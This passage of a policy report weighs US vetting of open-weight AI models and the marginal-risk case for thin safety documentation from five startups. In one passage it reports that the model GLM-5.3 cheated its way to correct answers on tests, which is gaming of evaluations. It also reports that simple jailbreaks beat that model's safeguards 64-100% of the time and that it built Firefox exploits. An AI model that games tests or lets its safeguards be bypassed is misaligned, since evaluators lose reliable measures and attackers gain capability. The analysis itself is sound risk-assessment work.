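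On 4 August, officials showed AI companies the framework they had designed under the order. It defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

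The exemption was provisional from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies on the same day that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. FutureSearch describes the exemption as finalised, which makes it sound more settled than it was. Fortune (2026) found that even companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

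Nine days after the meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models in its testing once they reached frontier-level capability. That rule might still have left out Beam and Inkling, because neither was near the frontier. Testing would also have remained voluntary.

It is unclear whether the change took effect. A White House technology strategy published in August doesn't mention open weights, but the administration was still due to publish a separate plan for AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). On 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that officials still hadn't released the framework. The day before, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent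 advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Searches in early December found neither a published framework nor confirmation that it now covers open models.

The federal government may also override the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's December 2025 order for agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress could override the laws more directly, since an executive order can't repeal a state law. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended many state laws on AI models for three years. According to a document from one sponsor's office quoted by Roll Call (2026), the draft would have "federalized"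 the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a national framework based on risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. The June draft would have gone further on training data. The sponsor's document listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would override and did not mention moving its requirements into federal law. The override would have removed the only American disclosure law that clearly applies to all five companies.

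## Is short safety documentation justified for these models?

A company could defend a thin safety document by arguing that its model changes very little. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Models at least as capable as this one are already available to download.
2. Releasing one more therefore adds little risk.
3. Extensive safety testing is worth its cost only when a release might add a lot of risk.
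4. So extensive testing of this model isn't worth its cost, and a short document is enough.

None of the five companies makes the whole argument. Thinking Machines and Reflection rely on its first two steps, but they tested their models first. Nous makes a similar case but cites books and search engines instead of other models. Arcee and Deep Cogito don't appear to have given any reason for publishing so little, though a sympathetic outsider might make this argument for them.

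### Where the argument comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail the idea of marginal risk, which is how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that only repeats what anyone can read about a pathogen on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

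Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place, then gives evidence of the added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analyses, they found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, on the evidence of early 2024. Open models added a great deal to the risk of sexual images of real people being made without consent, because users could retrain an image model on a particular person and easily get around the guardrails.

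So the method doesn't support step 3. Somebody has to do the analysis for each threat and write it up. Kapoor and colleagues also wanted developers of open models to disclose which safety practices they follow and which they leave to their customers. They warned that the method can't settle a release decision alone, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and misses dangers nobody has thought of.

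Thinking Machines and Reflection also make a different comparison from Kapoor and colleagues, who mainly compared open models as a group with closed models and older tools. The two startups compare one open model with other open models, which is a much easier test to pass because open models could be dangerous as a group even if each one adds little to the danger.

### Is an equally capable model already available?

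Short safety documentation is probably justified where hacking is concerned, because an attacker who wants an open model has little reason to wait for Trinity or Hermes. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite the US government's testing centre, CAISI, which had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

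GLM-5.3 also shows why a company has to test its model before claiming that it is nothing new. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5 on finding flaws, up from its predecessor's 77.2, and 54.4 on exploiting them, up from 24.4. Anyone who had assumed that the new version would be roughly like the old one would have badly underestimated its ability to exploit flaws.

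Whether two models count as equal can also depend on the test. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but well behind both at exploiting them. Scores can mislead even on a single test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what the security company Irregular, which also tested Beam, found when it examined GLM-5.3. If the older model's score includes answers it got by cheating, a new model could score lower and still be better at hacking.

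The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, the previous version, only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. This gives the first premise some support, but a company would still need its own biology results to know whether its model is more or less capable than GLM-5.2 in that area.

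The measurement can be simple. A company could run the same tests on its own model and one leading open model, suppress refusals in both, and publish both sets of scores. Few companies do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats marginal risk as a useful idea but says most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines.

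### Does one more model add little risk?

Two equally capable models can differ in how much they help an attacker, for example because one has a lower price per task, as with Beam. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' performance and costs on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the shorter tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, so the same budget buys about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

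Hardware also affects which models should be compared. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. For someone with an ordinary computer, Hermes 4 14B or one of the smaller Cogito models should therefore be compared with the best model of similar size. Unskilled users can download copies that someone else has already stripped of safeguards, as Tse and colleagues point out, but they still need a machine that can run them.

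Thinking Machines Lab accepts much of this. It calls the finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, customisability or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. These are the right concerns, but the company published no figures for any of them.

Government offices and cautious businesses that won't run Chinese software can use the startups' American models, but this wider adoption probably doesn't matter much for misuse. Criminals are unlikely to avoid Chinese models, and they could already download GLM-5.3.

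Wider adoption does increase accidents, though, and the marginal-risk argument fails for those. A company that lets Trinity sort its email needs to know how easily a malicious message can take control of the model, even if other models have the same weakness. The argument was designed for deliberate misuse, so at most it could justify leaving out results on weapons and hacking, but not on prompt injection, conversations with suicidal users or how often the model refuses.

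### When each release is compared with the last

The definition behind Beam's "Limited" rating lets small increases in risk accumulate, and even an honest company can miss those increases because of measurement error. Suppose a test can't distinguish scores less than five points apart. A company releases a model that is really four points above the best one available and reports no measurable difference. If four more companies in turn do the same, the last model is twenty points above the starting level, though no company has reported an increase.

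*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. The least careful developer can also set the standard for everyone else, because one company can release, "with minimal evaluation", a model that another thinks too dangerous to open (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but notes that some large companies' safety frameworks already let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

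The bluntest objection comes from a LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, which compares AI developers to a biology laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that the laboratory shouldn't be excused because other laboratories are dangerous too. A commenter illustrates the problem with three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can therefore correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though an 80% risk from any one of them would be intolerable.

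These criticisms apply less to a company whose models are well behind the best open models. If a model is weaker than GLM-5.3 in every way that matters to an attacker, publishing it can't raise the maximum capability available to attackers, and nobody else can use it to justify going further. The drift comes from companies at or near the top, and from companies that wrongly believe they are below it. Arcee's Trinity probably doesn't cause drift. Inkling 2 Small might be less clear-cut, because Artificial Analysis ranks it above a model that led the open field a month or so earlier.

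Comparing models with a fixed baseline would solve most of the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already released, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they mean. A company can report both. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss when it compared the model with Chinese open models and with human experts, whose scores stay the same when a new model comes out.

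### The capability lag

The gap between closed and open models shows how quickly the baseline moves. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in this area. At that pace, the best open models should have reached a similar level in September or October 2026.

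They got there slightly sooner. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GPT-5.4 scored 157 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, scored 165. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than six months after GPT-5.4. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests, but AISI's separate tests agree fairly well. In July, the institute estimated a lag of four to seven months. It later found that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November performed about as well as a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

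These estimates compare the best closed models with the best open ones, which are Chinese, so they don't show that any of the five American startups has reached GPT-5.4's level. A startup three months behind Z.ai would reach it around the end of November 2026, and one a year behind in August 2027. The published documents are too vague to tell where most of the five fall on that timeline. OpenAI also doesn't use Epoch's index to decide whether a model is "High", so matching GPT-5.4's score doesn't prove that a model would cross OpenAI's threshold.

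But the lag makes the marginal-risk argument odd, because the same model can add a lot of risk or only a little depending on when it is released. Suppose a startup had finished a model in March that was as good at hacking as GPT-5.4. Publishing the weights then would have given attackers something they couldn't download anywhere else. If the startup had waited until September, it could have published the same weights and truthfully said that they added little, even though the model would be just as useful to an attacker. Waiting would have given defenders six months to prepare, but that would have helped only if they used the time.

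It is still unclear how much harm the new baseline has done. In the weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert argued that there was little public sign of change and even an open release of Claude Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted to being nervous. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

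### Can a small company afford the tests?

The computing for some serious tests costs very little. One of AISI's tests is a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens on such a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI did ten runs for most models, which comes to about $460 at GLM-5.2's price or $12 at DeepSeek's. It also gave each model five attempts at 70 shorter tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a total of at most 875 million tokens, or about $400 at GLM-5.2's average price. Both sets of tests together would have cost Arcee less than 0.01% of the $20 million it spent on Trinity Large.

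These figures leave out staff and the work of building the tests, which are probably the larger expenses. Losing even one engineer for a month would affect a company of 30 people. Trials with human volunteers cost even more, so it is reasonable for a company of that size not to run them. But the free public tests of dangerous knowledge and refusals would have taken Arcee very little extra work. Lack of money is a good excuse for running few tests but not for running none, and it doesn't excuse Thinking Machines or Reflection at all.

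This justification for short documentation also doesn't apply to results a company already has. Thinking Machines, for example, could have published its scores for its refusal-suppressed variants with almost no effort.

Published work supports asking less of weaker models. Tse and colleagues, who work for Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, recommend only "lighter-touch measures" for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. Z.ai has an obvious interest in light rules, but the recommendation is sensible. Tse and colleagues still expect basic safety practices and documentation for the models they consider safest to release. They also want developers to retest a model after any material change to its later training, which is the part Deep Cogito and Nous do.

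### Could customers or outsiders do the testing?

Customers know more than the developer about how they will use a model. A hospital, for example, knows who will use it, which records it can reach and which mistakes would do the most harm, so the hospital should test the finished system however much testing the developer has done. If the hospital retrains the model, it must test it again, because even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

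That is a reason for more documentation rather than less. A customer can only tell whether its own changes made the model worse if it knows how the original behaved. It also makes more sense for the developer to run a basic test once than for a thousand customers to repeat it. And customers have almost no reason to check whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon. The developer needs to look for dangers to people who aren't customers, because it is the only party certain to have the model before release.

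Outside researchers are a better answer to that problem. CAISI and Anthropic both published assessments of GLM-5.3 within about a month after its weights were released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the earlier example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier.

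But outsiders concentrate on the strongest models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open model. The only outside safety test found for Trinity Large used 30 prompts and had unreliable grading. Few outsiders will therefore test a model that is unremarkable enough for the marginal-risk argument to work. If its developer publishes nothing either, nobody has checked the claim that it is unremarkable.

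Outsiders also can't learn everything about a model from its weights. Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare attempts to filter dangerous training data, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. They conclude that open-model safety needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

For a model well behind the leading open ones, a page or two of safety documentation would probably be enough. It could give the model's scores, with refusals suppressed, on a few tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking, next to the scores of a named open model and human experts. It would also need refusal rates, a prompt-injection result for any model sold for agent work, and a list of what the company didn't test. Arcee, Deep Cogito and Nous have published nothing like this for their main models.

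### Why do the five companies differ so much?

Funding seems to explain only part of the difference in what these companies disclose. The two that raised billions describe by far the most testing. But Arcee and Nous had each raised tens of millions of dollars when they released Trinity and Hermes 4, and Nous published refusal scores along with the responses behind them, while Arcee published no safety scores.

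The founders' backgrounds fit about as well. Mira Murati came from OpenAI and Reflection's founders came from Google DeepMind, so they had seen large laboratories prepare releases. But Deep Cogito's founders also came from Google, and one of them had worked at DeepMind, so such experience evidently isn't enough.

Customers may influence which tests a company runs. Reflection supplies the US Departments of Energy and War, and its named outside testers looked at hacking and prompt injection, which such buyers would presumably ask about. Thinking Machines sells retraining, so it had a practical reason to study how retraining affects refusals. Nous attracts people who are tired of refusals and publishes a score that shows how rarely its models refuse.

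A company's convictions are harder to separate from its business interests. A belief in user control is compatible with a lot of testing or very little. Nous clearly believes that users should decide how a model behaves. Thinking Machines Lab similarly writes that people who do the work "should be able to shape their models directly", but it still tested for weapons and sabotage risks.

Legal requirements explain the layout of Inkling's card better than they explain which tests any of the companies ran. Inkling is probably above the EU's computation threshold, but Reflection wrote a much longer account of Beam, whose first stage of training took about a third as much computation. Timing might matter more, since Inkling and Beam came out after Claude Mythos had made AI cyberattacks a public concern in spring 2026, whereas Hermes 4 and Cogito v2.1 came out in 2025.

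Five companies are far too few to show which of these explanations is right. Even if each of the five main causes (money, background, customers, conviction and law) were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and five companies could cover at most five. The causes also tend to occur together. Thinking Machines and Reflection have the most money, founders from large laboratories and the most recent first releases, so it is impossible to tell from their records which of these made the difference.

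Following one company over time would be more informative. Arcee and Nous have both raised much more money since they released the models discussed here, while their founders and stated beliefs have stayed largely the same. If they publish dangerous-capability scores for their next models, lack of money will look like a better explanation for why they didn't before, though pressure from customers and regulators may also have grown by then.
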